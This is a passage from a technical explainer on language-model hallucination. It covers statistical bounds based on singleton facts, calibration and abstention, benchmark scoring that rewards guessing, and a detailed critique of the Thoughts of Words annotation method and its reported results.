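and its slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. The size of this slope is $\delta$. If the model gives $A$ too much probability, making $s$ slightly smaller reduces the loss, and if it gives $A$ too little, making $s$ slightly larger does. Training that can make this simple adjustment will continue until the two totals nearly match.

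In the world of 100 people, a more cautious model could put 99% of its probability on the 80 birthdays it has learned. The table compares this model with the calibrated model and with one that has learned all 100 birthdays. The loss is an average over new true statements from the source.

| Model | Loss per statement | False statements generated |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, 80 birthdays learned | 5.79 | 19.9% |
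| Cautious, 80 birthdays learned | 6.21 | 1.0% |
| All 100 birthdays learned | 4.61 | 0% |

The cautious model generates far fewer falsehoods but has a higher loss, because a fifth of the new statements are about people to whom it gave almost no probability. Training would push it towards the calibrated model.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 partly support this account. On a multiple-choice exam, the probabilities the base model gave its answers closely matched how often they were right, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. But as Kalai and Vempala note, choosing among four options is different from generating statements. Calibration over statements is hard to measure in a real model because the same fact can be worded in so many ways.

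### Does pretraining encourage falsehoods?

In a talk on Kalai and colleagues' work, Vempala said that pretraining "provably encourages hallucinations". Whether that is right depends on what "encourages" means.

Giving a statement more probability never lowers the loss merely because the statement is false. In the theorems' ideal setting, the source contains no false statements, so moving probability from a false statement to the true one would lower the loss. Of the three models, the one that has learned all 100 birthdays has the lowest loss. With real training text, giving probability to a repeated misconception can lower the loss, as in the example of the composer and Vienna, but that is a separate cause of error.

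When a model can't tell true statements from false ones, its loss is lowest if it spreads probability over all of them. For the birthday of an unfamiliar person, a probability of 1/365 for each date accurately summarizes what the model has learned. The falsehood appears when a program has to turn those probabilities into a single date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Lowering the temperature wouldn't fix this. It reduces errors when the model chooses its own subject, because it favours well-known facts, much as in the cautious model. But if a user asks about an unfamiliar person, every date is about equally likely, so the most probable one is no more likely to be correct than the rest.

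So pretraining can lead a model to make false statements even though it doesn't reward falsehood. A later training stage could use the low, evenly spread probabilities as a signal to make the model abstain.

### How abstention escapes the bound

Kalai and Vempala write that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, despite the title of their paper. Kalai and colleagues say more explicitly that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid ever stating a falsehood by answering a fixed set of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else. But it would predict text very poorly, because people write "I don't know" much less often than the program would.

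An assistant can also avoid errors by declining to answer about particular subjects. Suppose it gives the 80 birthdays it has learned and declines to answer about the other 20 people. The source still states their birthdays, so the assistant's probabilities no longer match the source, $\delta$ rises to 20%, and the bound falls to about zero. A base model is unlikely to do this by itself because, as Kalai and Vempala observe, writers of ordinary documents rarely stop mid-sentence to say they don't know something.

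*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes hallucination as a form of miscalibration. This seems to contradict the argument above only because the two measure calibration against different outcomes. Kalai and Vempala compare a model's probabilities with how often statements appear in text, while the 2026 paper compares a model's confidence with reality. An assistant that abstains on unfamiliar birthdays is badly calibrated to text but can be well calibrated about whether its answers are correct, which is what matters to users.

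### Grading that rewards guessing

In principle, a model can avoid inventing facts by abstaining, but assistants still invent them after post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Scoring by accuracy alone favours guessing over abstaining, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide might still score an abstention below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

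"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) argues that more hallucination tests are unlikely to help, because a developer who reduces guessing would still lose points on the many tests that reward it. The paper proposes changing the main tests instead and stating the scoring rule in each question. For example, a question could include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% sure, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. Some human exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the SAT.

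Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the incentive on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*. They had each of four leading models answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if the two agreed and abstained otherwise. The wrong-answer figures below follow from their reported accuracy and net scores.

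| Model | Correct, answering once | Correct, abstaining on disagreement | Wrong, answering once | Wrong, abstaining on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method removed a third to two-thirds of the wrong answers, but every model's accuracy fell. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When a point was subtracted for each wrong answer, all four models scored higher with the method than without it, even when the questions didn't mention the penalty.

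Stating the rule in the question let the researchers check whether models adjusted their guessing to the penalty for errors. The models abstained more when told that errors were heavily penalized, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero when answering once, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. The researchers also report that their method raised accuracy when they told the model always to guess. In that condition, however, the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so this was a different method.

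The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a technique that prevents false statements, but not how much of the hallucination in current assistants comes from developers trying to raise those scores. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, and the company released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its frequent abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA somewhat. Reinforcement learning with the 1-or-0 reward that Li and Ng describe can cause hallucination more directly, because the scoring rule is used to train the model.

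### Could enough data make errors negligible?

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good data the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. They were answering a 2024 theorem from the theory of computation, although their title looks like a reply to Kalai and Vempala. According to that 2024 theorem, one can define correct answers so that every computer program gets infinitely many questions wrong.

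Suzuki and colleagues accept this but reply that infinitely many questions can still be very rare together. If users ask question number $i$ with probability $(1/2)^{i+1}$, counting from zero, the questions from number 20 onwards have a combined probability of about one in a million, so almost nobody would notice if a program failed on every one of them.

Their proof uses a program that memorizes question-answer pairs and returns a blank for anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than $10^{28}$ possible strings of 20 characters. They also prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about language or about which answers are correct. They present the program only as a tool for the proof. They intend the proof to show that the theorem from computation can't explain practical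 failures.

They place Kalai and Vempala's result outside their scope because, they say, it concerns training text whose distribution differs from the real world's. In fact, Kalai and Vempala draw the training text from the true distribution, and the gap arises because any finite sample misses something. The two results are compatible. With so much data that no relevant fact is missing, the singleton rate approaches zero and so does the bound, but with realistic amounts, many facts appear once or never.

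The memorizing program also shows why abstaining is useful. Suzuki and colleagues generally count its blank replies as hallucinations, because a blank isn't an acceptable answer. If a blank instead counts as declining to answer, the program never states a falsehood, however little training data it has.

### Testing the relationship by experiment

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and generated 10,000 new ones. By changing how often training records repeated, they varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100%. As it increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to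 about 50%.

That supports the predicted direction but isn't a strict test of the bound. A slope of one half is compatible with the bound only because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns say they used the bound as a guide and didn't check it exactly.

Their second experiment tested whether adding miscalibration would reduce false statements. They fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and repeated some of them. In T5-Small, repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly.

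The repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it produces them more often and produces uncertain statements, which include most of the falsehoods, less often. Like the cautious model in the table, it makes fewer errors without learning about anyone new. Miao and Kearns warn that it may bring up the repeated facts too often.

Late repetition reduced false statements in the two T5 models but increased them in the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repetition at the start of training reduced false statements in GPT-2 by 8 to 10%, and repetition at both stages helped neither type. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence about what repetition would do in a modern assistant, though the experiments support the broader link between rare facts, calibration and false statements.

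### Errors that the singleton rate doesn't explain

The title of a published article usually appears in many places, such as the author's website, library catalogues and other articles' reference lists. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their bound doesn't account for these and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. If so, letting a model consult a database could fix the problem, even if the database were built entirely from the model's training text.

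Kalai and colleagues class such cases as errors of a poor model, meaning that the training text contains what is needed but the model can't represent or use it. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. In "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", the two words before the final pronoun are "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her" and "his". If the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence up to that point can avoid the error because the first word indicates which pronoun should follow.

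Counting letters is a more current example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The model reads tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters, which makes counting difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Writing out the steps helped because the question already contained everything needed for the answer.

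### What explanations could add

An explanation in the training text may help in the same way when a word follows from what came before. In the Bruce Lee passage, a note that noon plus two hours is 2 pm makes the missed flight predictable. A model that learns to write such steps could predict new passages better, and it should make fewer errors on derivable facts. The theory allows this but doesn't guarantee it.

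For an arbitrary fact there is nothing to derive. If all 365 dates are equally likely given the earlier text, the lowest possible average loss on an unfamiliar birthday is $\ln 365$, or 5.90. An explanation based only on that earlier text can't reduce it, however intelligent its writer. Suppose instead that the annotator looks ahead and mentions the date in the explanation. The date then becomes easy to predict, but only because the model has already had to predict the explanation. With $t$ for the explanation, $d$ for the date and $x$ for the earlier text,

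$$-\ln P(t, d \mid x) = -\ln P(t \mid x) - \ln P(d \mid x, t).$$

A model trained on text annotated with explanations can be uncertain about the explanation instead of the date. When it writes about an unfamiliar person, it may invent an explanation and then a date to match.

An annotator model could add information by writing in a birthday it had learned elsewhere. This would distil a fact into the text, and a plain sentence stating the birthday would work equally well. If notes only repeated the birthdays already in the text, no birthday would be a singleton any more, but the text would still contain no information about the people it had left out. The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent statements, so the apparent improvement would be an artefact of the copying.

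The remaining option is to mark the uncertainty, for instance with a note that nothing earlier predicts the date. A base model trained on such text will tend to write the note and then a date, because the training text continues that way. The output still contains the false statement unless post-training, or a rule in the surrounding program, makes the model stop after the note.

Adding honest abstentions to the training text reduces errors only in proportion to how often they appear. If half of the texts about unfamiliar people say "I don't know" and the other half give a date, a calibrated model also abstains about half the time, and its errors on those people fall by about half. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that removing errors from the training text and adding abstentions would be enough to solve most of the problem.

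Annotation is also difficult because a model may know a date that can't be predicted from the passage. A passage about physics may contain no clue to Einstein's birthday, but the model has read the date many times elsewhere. Notes based only on the passage would mark his birthday and a stranger's as equally unpredictable, and training the model to abstain wherever such notes appear would suppress correct answers along with invented ones. To teach abstention well, developers need to find out which facts the model has learned, and they can't determine that from the training text alone.

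## 2024: attaching explanations to single words

Ordinary next-word training applies the same loss to words that follow from the earlier text and words that nobody could have guessed. In 2024 several research groups tried to treat the two kinds differently. Some had models write out the unstated reasoning that leads to the next words, and one stopped training on words that a model had little chance of learning to predict. Thoughts of Words combines the two ideas by explaining the predictable words and labelling the others as unpredictable. Xu and colleagues released it in October 2024 and presented it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

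### Rationales that help predict the text

The closest precursor, Quiet-STaR, grew out of *STaR*, a method for questions with known answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write a rationale, a short piece of reasoning, before answering each training question. They trained the model on the rationales that led to correct answers, then repeated the process. If the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale that led there, and trained it on that rationale as if it had never seen the hint.

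*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) extended this to ordinary text, with the words that come next replacing the answer. At every token, the model writes several short rationales without seeing the rest of the text. It then predicts the following tokens with and without each rationale and blends the two predictions using a learned weight. Reinforcement learning favours rationales that make the actual continuation more probable than the average rationale at that position does. In a passage about magnesium nitride, for example, one useful rationale included the fact that the reaction starts from magnesium, which made it easier to predict that the next step was heating the metal.

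The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a base model, on mathematical web pages from a collection called OpenWebMath. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. The model had no training on either test. Rationales made almost no difference to the average token, and most of the benefit came on tokens that were hard to predict. This makes sense because easy tokens, such as the ending of "the person is run-", require little reasoning. The method takes a lot of computation because the model writes many tokens of rationale for each token of text.

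Zelikman and colleagues also point out that rationales would not help a model that already predicted text as well as possible. Rationales help real models by breaking a difficult prediction into easier steps. This fits the statistical argument about birthdays, which are hard to predict because the model lacks the information and has no easier steps to take.

*RATIONALYST* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used rationales to supervise another model's reasoning. The researchers had Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, read passages from The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and write down the unstated reasoning after each sentence. For example, if Harry Potter uses magic where he shouldn't and is then punished, the missing step is that people who break rules get punished. The researchers kept a rationale only if it made the text after it more probable. They also told the model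 to leave answers out, which matters because a rationale that gave away the next words would easily pass this filter.

On ordinary web pages, only 2.9% of about 853,000 rationales passed the filter, even though it accepted any improvement. On the question-and-answer site StackExchange, 29.8% passed. Some rationales may have failed because inserted comments disrupt a model that isn't used to them, a problem Quiet-STaR also describes. Still, the figures suggest that most explanations a model can write for ordinary web text don't help it predict that text.

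Jiang and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama on the rationales that survived filtering, plus some from two sets of reasoning questions. When another model solves a problem, this copy writes a rationale at each step, and the program picks the most probable candidate for the next step given that rationale. Accuracy rose by 2.1 to 5.7 percentage points on seven reasoning tests. Because the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote, filtered and learned from the rationales, the gain can't come from a stronger model's knowledge.

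### Skipping words that a model can't learn to predict

*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) left the text unchanged but changed which tokens count towards the loss. The researchers first tracked the loss on about 320,000 tokens while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on OpenWebMath. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens, so the model had little left to learn from them. It fell noticeably for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. The researchers think the last group was probably hard to predict because the text itself doesn't determine those tokens.

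To find the useful tokens, they trained a reference model on a smaller collection of high-quality text. They then scored each token $x_i$ by its excess loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_i) = \mathcal{L}_\theta(x_i) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(x_i)$$

The first term on the right is the loss of the model in training, and the second is the loss of the reference model. Suppose both models have a loss of 5.9 on a stranger's birthday. The excess loss is zero, so the program is likely to skip that token. If the model in training has a loss of 3.0 on the result of a sum and the reference model has a loss of 0.8, the excess is 2.2, which suggests the model in training has something to learn. In each batch of text, only the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss count towards training. The model still reads the other tokens as context.

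After training on OpenWebMath this way, the 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics and science tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same collection. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. Part of this gain may come from indirect distillation, because the reference model's training text included material written by OpenAI's GPT models.

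Xu and colleagues claim that telling models which words are unpredictable can reduce hallucination, and they cite Rho-1 as partial support. The support is thin because the model in Rho-1 never receives this information and the main results are mathematics scores. Rho-1 does show that a model can still improve without the training signal from many tokens.

### How Thoughts of Words annotates a text

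Xu and colleagues took the first 3,000 documents from OpenWebMath and the first 3,000 from C4, a general collection of web pages, and picked 15 words at random from each document. For each word separately, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only the text before it, along with five worked examples of the task. GPT-4o wrote a short thought about what should come next and then guessed the word.

The next step sorts the words into four categories. Words on a standard list of very common words, such as "the", are trivial and get no thought. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, then compares each remaining thought with the actual word. The word is an exact match if the thought accurately predicts it, and soft consistent if the thought only roughly predicts it. Under the prompt for this comparison, the thought needs to imply the word only in general terms. All other words are unpredictable.

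GPT-4o-mini also shortens the thoughts for exact-match and soft-consistent words to at most 15 words. A program inserts each thought just before its word, between an opening and a closing tag. An unpredictable word gets only the label "unpredictable". The tags are new tokens, so the numbers that represent them need starting values. As in Quiet-STaR, the researchers copied the values for a long dash, which writers often use to mark a pause.

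Take the sentence "The concert began at 7 pm and lasted 3 hours, so at 10 Ilse took a taxi home." Four of its words might go through the process like this:

| Word | GPT-4o's thought and guess | Category | Text inserted before the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A 7 pm start plus 3 hours makes 10 pm. Guess: "10" | Exact match | A 7 pm start plus 3 hours gives 10. |
| Ilse | The sentence will probably turn to the audience. Guess: "the" | Unpredictable | unpredictable |
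| a | None needed | Trivial | None |
| taxi | Someone going home late might use public transport or a cab. Guess: "bus" | Soft consistent | Probably a means of transport for getting home at night. |

With curly brackets standing in for the tags, the training text would read:

> The concert began at 7 pm and lasted 3 hours, so at {A 7 pm start plus 3 hours gives 10.} 10 {unpredictable} Ilse took a {Probably a means of transport for getting home at night.} taxi home.

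Training uses the ordinary next-word loss on all of this, including the thoughts and the tags, so the model learns to write thoughts as well as use them. Unlike Quiet-STaR, the method needs no reinforcement learning and no change to the model's design, but it needs a stronger model to write the thoughts. GPT-4o-mini checks whether a thought agrees with the word, but unlike in Rationalyst, no filter checks whether the thought makes the word easier for the smaller model to predict.

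### Why the annotator first works without the answer

Xu and colleagues hid the next word from GPT-4o because they wanted actual reasoning from the earlier text, and they expected an annotator with the whole document to produce superficial paraphrases. If GPT-4o could see the next word, it could make up a reason for almost anything. Shown "Ilse", it might write that the story now needs a character with a German name. Hiding the word also makes the sorting possible, because a failed guess is evidence that the word was hard to predict.

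Hints do less damage in STaR because its questions mostly have one right answer, and a rationale that leads to it has a fair chance of being sound. Ordinary text often has many acceptable next words. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about Mary, who works in a hospital and spends her day with patients and medical staff. The passage continues "Mary is a", and the next word is "nurse". "Doctor" would also fit, but the model tested already preferred "nurse". The paper warns that rewarding reasoning for supporting the one word that came next can turn a mild preference into a confident argument that no other word was possible. This warning is about a group of reinforcement learning methods, but an annotator that works backwards from the answer can make the same mistake.

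Thoughts of Words partly reintroduces this problem when it shortens the thoughts. For exact-match words, GPT-4o-mini receives only the context and the thought, which already contains the right guess. For soft-consistent words, it also receives the actual next word, with instructions to take that word into account when shortening the thought. Xu and colleagues did this to remove misleading detail, so that the thought would lead to the word that follows.

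GPT-J completed "Yutaka Abe died in" with "Tokyo", but the correct word is "Kyoto". GPT-4o might predict a Japanese city and also guess "Tokyo". GPT-4o-mini could reasonably label this guess soft consistent, since Kyoto is also a Japanese city. A good short version of the reasoning would be "probably a city in Japan". But with "Kyoto" in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini might write that the context suggests Kyoto, which it doesn't. The smaller model being trained would then learn from an explanation that presents an arbitrary fact as a conclusion. Soft-consistent words outnumber exact matches by about 1.4 to 1, so most of the written explanations pass through this step.

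### The amount of annotation

The final training text contains 73,030 thoughts. Fifteen words from each of 6,000 documents would make 90,000, and the difference is probably mostly trivial words. The annotations increased the text from about 8.0 million tokens to 9.8 million.

| Version of the text | Tokens | Average tokens per thought |
|---|---|---|
| Without thoughts | 8.0 million | None |
| Thoughts as GPT-4o wrote them | 13.6 million | 67.0 |
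| Only soft-consistent thoughts shortened | 11.0 million | 30.3 |
| All thoughts shortened | 9.8 million | 14.4 |

The thoughts average 14.4 tokens each, so they account for about 1.1 million of the 1.8 million extra tokens. The tags may account for most of the rest, if each tag counts as several tokens.

Annotation is also much sparser than the examples suggest. Xu and colleagues illustrate the method by putting five thoughts into the two sentences of the Bruce Lee passage, but the actual training data has about one thought for every 110 tokens of original text. A sentence as short as the one about Ilse would usually have none. The researchers placed the thoughts before randomly chosen words, so the model gets no systematic guidance about where a thought would be useful, whereas Quiet-STaR at least learns how much weight to give each rationale.

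### How reliable are the labels?

To check GPT-4o-mini's sorting, Xu and colleagues took 200 examples and judged by hand whether each thought really explained or implied the word after it. They report a Cohen's kappa of 47.76 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If chance would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.48 means GPT-4o-mini and the human judges agreed in 74% of cases.

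Xu and colleagues call this fair agreement. On the usual scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, but McHugh, in a guide to the measure for health researchers, considers values below 0.60 inadequate. That standard is strict for training data, since a model can learn from imperfect examples and no single label decides a patient's treatment. But a model is supposed to learn from these labels when a word is predictable, so mistakes in them matter more than random errors elsewhere in the text.

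The most important errors are false positives, in which GPT-4o-mini accepts a thought that the human judges reject. These made up about 25% of all examples, including those that GPT-4o-mini had labelled unpredictable, so the error rate among accepted thoughts must be higher. If it accepted two thirds of the examples, about 38% of the accepted thoughts were bad. The reported figure of 25.19% can't come from 200 cases, but it fits 33 out of 131 or 34 out of 135, which suggests that Xu and colleagues left out the trivial words. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 33%.

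A false positive puts an explanation where the label "unpredictable" should have been. If the thought plainly doesn't fit the word, the model may learn to ignore its own thoughts. If the thought sounds convincing, the model may learn to give confident reasons for words that the context doesn't support, as in the example of Mary the nurse. That would encourage the guessing that the method is meant to prevent. If GPT-4o-mini instead rejects a valid thought, that would make the model too cautious about words it could have worked out.

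Xu and colleagues rely on the shortening step to deal with the noise. Shortening can remove rambling and irrelevant detail, but it can't make an unpredictable word predictable. When GPT-4o-mini wrongly labels a thought soft consistent, showing it the actual word during shortening may only make the bad explanation more persuasive. A safer procedure would shorten the thought without showing the model the word, then repeat the comparison.

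### Two hypotheses about what the model learns

Xu and colleagues expect the explanations and the "unpredictable" labels to work in different ways. They first hypothesize that explanations teach a model how a word is connected to the earlier text, so that it relies less on which words usually occur together. This is plausible for "10" in the concert sentence, where the thought supplies a step that the writer left out. It is less convincing when GPT-4o guessed correctly from memory. Given "Albert Einstein was born in", GPT-4o will very likely answer "Ulm", and the word will count as an exact match. The thought may then contain little more than the association between Einstein and Ulm. The method checks only whether the guess was right, so it does not filter out correct guesses based on association.

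Under the second hypothesis, a model that learns which words are unpredictable, or only roughly predictable, will be less likely to fill a gap with a commonly associated word. If this works for facts, it could reduce hallucination directly. But most unpredictable words in ordinary text aren't facts that a model might get wrong. In the Bruce Lee passage, the label appears before "Kung-fu" and "martial", where the writer could have chosen other words. A model could become very good at recognising where a writer has a choice of wording without learning to recognise when it doesn't know a fact, such as someone's birthday.

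The labels also depend on what GPT-4o can recall, while the models in training are much smaller. If GPT-4o can recall an obscure date and the smaller model can't, the training text marks the date as predictable. The smaller model may learn that date from the thought, but it may also learn to guess similar dates that it can't recall.

The model can still state an invented birthday right after a correct label, because the actual word always follows the label in the training text. Researchers can test the two hypotheses separately by training one model on the explanations alone and another on both the explanations and the labels.

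## 2024 to 2025: what the word-level experiment showed

Xu and colleagues tested Thoughts of Words on five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-7B. They trained one copy of each model on the 6,000 annotated documents and another copy, the raw-text control, on the same documents without thoughts. The control was needed because further training on web pages and mathematics can change a model's scores even without annotations.

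Training lasted only 100 steps of 128 passages each. That makes 12,800 passages for 6,000 documents, so each document probably appeared two or three times.

Four of the six tests measure reasoning. The Quiet-STaR researchers also used two of them, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions. Xu and colleagues measured hallucination with TruthfulQA and HaluEval.

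For GSM8K, the model was prompted to think step by step, and a program took the last number in the output as the answer. The other five tests were multiple choice. Their prompt included three solved examples, and the program searched the output for the letter of the chosen option. An output without a recognisable answer counted as wrong.

### Gains over the raw-text control

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the four reasoning tests and the two hallucination tests.

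| Model | Reasoning, control | Reasoning, annotated | Gain | Hallucination tests, control | Hallucination tests, annotated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.2 | 53.9 | 6.7 | 34.1 | 41.4 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 32.8 | 41.7 | 8.9 | 25.4 | 30.4 | 5.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 51.9 | 60.9 | 9.0 | 36.6 | 47.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 61.8 | 3.1 | 38.8 | 44.9 | 6.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.2 | 26.8 | 2.7 | 33.1 | 35.0 | 1.9 |

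The annotated copy did better in 29 of the 30 comparisons on individual tests. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where the annotated copy scored 11.7% and the control 13.9%. Because the gains are consistent across models from different developers, the thoughts very probably had some effect that the plain documents did not have.

The size of the effect is less certain. The paper's abstract reports a reasoning gain of 7% to 9%, which fits only the three models that gained most. The average over all five is 6.1 points. Much of LLaMA3-8B's gain came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 17.3% to 40.0%. Its average gain on the other three reasoning tests was 4.4 points. Falcon-7B scored close to chance on every multiple-choice test, with or without thoughts, so its results are weak evidence either way.

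The GSM8K scores also look odd. The Qwen control beat every other control on the three other reasoning tests, but solved fewer mathematics problems than the Mistral and LLaMA3 controls. A model that does so well on those tests can probably solve more than 14% of school mathematics problems, so the prompt or the last-number rule may have lowered its score.

Longer answers may partly explain LLaMA3-8B's large gain. On GSM8K, the control's answers averaged 84 tokens, while the annotated copy's averaged 230. Writing out more of the working usually helps on such problems. The control might also have written out more if the prompt had included solved examples, but GSM8K was the only test whose prompt didn't.

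### How the models used their thoughts

Xu and colleagues print some of the outputs side by side. In one GSM8K problem, a giant's shoe is 8 feet 4 inches long, which is 10 inches more than 9 times the length of Bobby's shoe. The annotated copy converted the length to 100 inches in a thought, then correctly worked out that Bobby's shoe is 10 inches long. The control converted the length to 104 inches and got about 10.4.

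In a problem about laps around a track, the annotated copy put nearly the whole solution into a single thought of about 40 words. Each thought in the training text was meant to explain one word, and GPT-4o-mini had shortened these thoughts to at most 15 words. Here the model used a thought for ordinary step-by-step working. This is probably useful, but it means a gain on GSM8K is not direct evidence that the model better understands why one word follows another.

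Thoughts in other outputs were less useful. One CommonsenseQA question asks where people often keep travelling clothes. The annotated copy wrote three times in a row that the context suggests "suitcase" as the answer, although only the first thought came before the word "suitcase". With the thoughts removed, its sentence was "Clothes kept in a suitcase are traveling traveling clothes." It then chose the right option.

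Xu and colleagues list this kind of repetition as one of two main failures. The other is a thought that appears after the model has answered, too late to guide the answer. On GSM8K, a late thought could turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the program took a number from the thought as the answer.

Only one of the printed outputs contains the label "unpredictable". The question there is what mountain ranges such as the Alps are formed from, and the label comes before "Mountain", the first word of the explanation. The model then chose the correct option, so the label marked a choice of wording rather than a fact the model didn't know, though a single output is weak evidence.

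### What "up to 10%" measures

According to the abstract, Thoughts of Words can "reduce model hallucination by up to 10%". This figure refers to LLaMA3-8B, whose average accuracy on two multiple-choice tests rose by 10.6 percentage points. Xu and colleagues did not count false statements in the models' free-form text, so the figure doesn't mean a user would see 10% fewer false statements.

A gain in multiple-choice accuracy may not carry over to free writing. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) reports that multiple-choice scores overestimate what models can do and can shift with trivial changes to the options. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their models in conversation, where most users encounter hallucinations.

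The tests also gave abstentions zero, the same score as a false answer. So the experiment could not detect whether the label "unpredictable" had taught a model to admit when it didn't know something, which is the most direct way the label might reduce hallucination.

The two tests contributed to the average as follows, with accuracy again in percent:

| Model | TruthfulQA, control | TruthfulQA, annotated | HaluEval, control | HaluEval, annotated |
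|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 40.8 | 35.5 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 31.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 30.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 46.4 | 36.8 | 43.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 21.5 | 23.6 | 44.7 | 46.5 |

TruthfulQA provides the better evidence. Four of the models gained 5.6 to 13.3 points, and their annotated copies scored above chance, which is roughly 17% to 25%. In one printed example, the question is what happens to your pants if you tell a lie. The control hallucinated a "pants on fire test" for finding out whether someone is lying and concluded that the pants will be set on fire. The annotated copy called this a common misconception and answered that nothing happens.

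But a model can often reject a popular misconception by recognising it as a joke or a saying, so the result gives little reason to expect models to make up fewer birthdays.

### HaluEval scores below chance

The HaluEval scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how many options each question had, which neither the paper nor the front page of Xu and colleagues' code repository states. The number was almost certainly two. Xu and colleagues used 10,000 HaluEval questions and converted two-way tests into multiple choice. Li and colleagues built HaluEval's question-answering part from 10,000 questions, each with one right and one false answer, and the dialogue and summary parts have the same form. The options could have been the two answers, or "yes" and "no" when asked whether a given answer contains a hallucination. Guessing would score 50% in both cases.

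Nine of the ten HaluEval scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. The best, 51.1%, is only about 2% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Most of the gains therefore raise a score from well below chance to slightly below it.

Guessing on every question should score about 50%. A model can score lower by leaving questions unanswered, as the controls sometimes did. Asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, a control wrote that a snake is a reptile that lives in the grass and repeated the sentence many times without choosing an option. For a question about travelling clothes, a control described the options one after another and reached no conclusion. Both examples come from CommonsenseQA, where LLaMA3-8B's control averaged 172 tokens per answer and the annotated copy averaged 81.

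Li and colleagues' own results include a more extreme case. Alpaca, an early open chatbot, scored 6.7% when judging whether an answer contained a hallucination. Li and colleagues suggest that models do badly on HaluEval because the false samples look so much like the true ones. That would explain scores near 50%, but to score 6.7%, a model would have to pick the wrong label nearly every time or, more plausibly, rarely give a usable answer.

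A model could look more truthful just by answering more questions. Suppose Mistral's control guessed on 71 of every 100 HaluEval questions and rambled on the rest, while the annotated copy guessed on 84. They would get about 35.5 and 42 right, which are their actual scores. The number of wrong answers chosen would also rise from 35.5 to 42, yet the paper would report the change as a reduction in hallucination.

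Alternatively, the models may have answered but tended to prefer the false option. HaluEval's false answers are often longer than the true ones, and a base model might favour them because they look more complete. In that case, the thoughts would have weakened this preference, but not enough to make most of the models better than chance. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing how many outputs contained a usable answer and how many of those answers were right.

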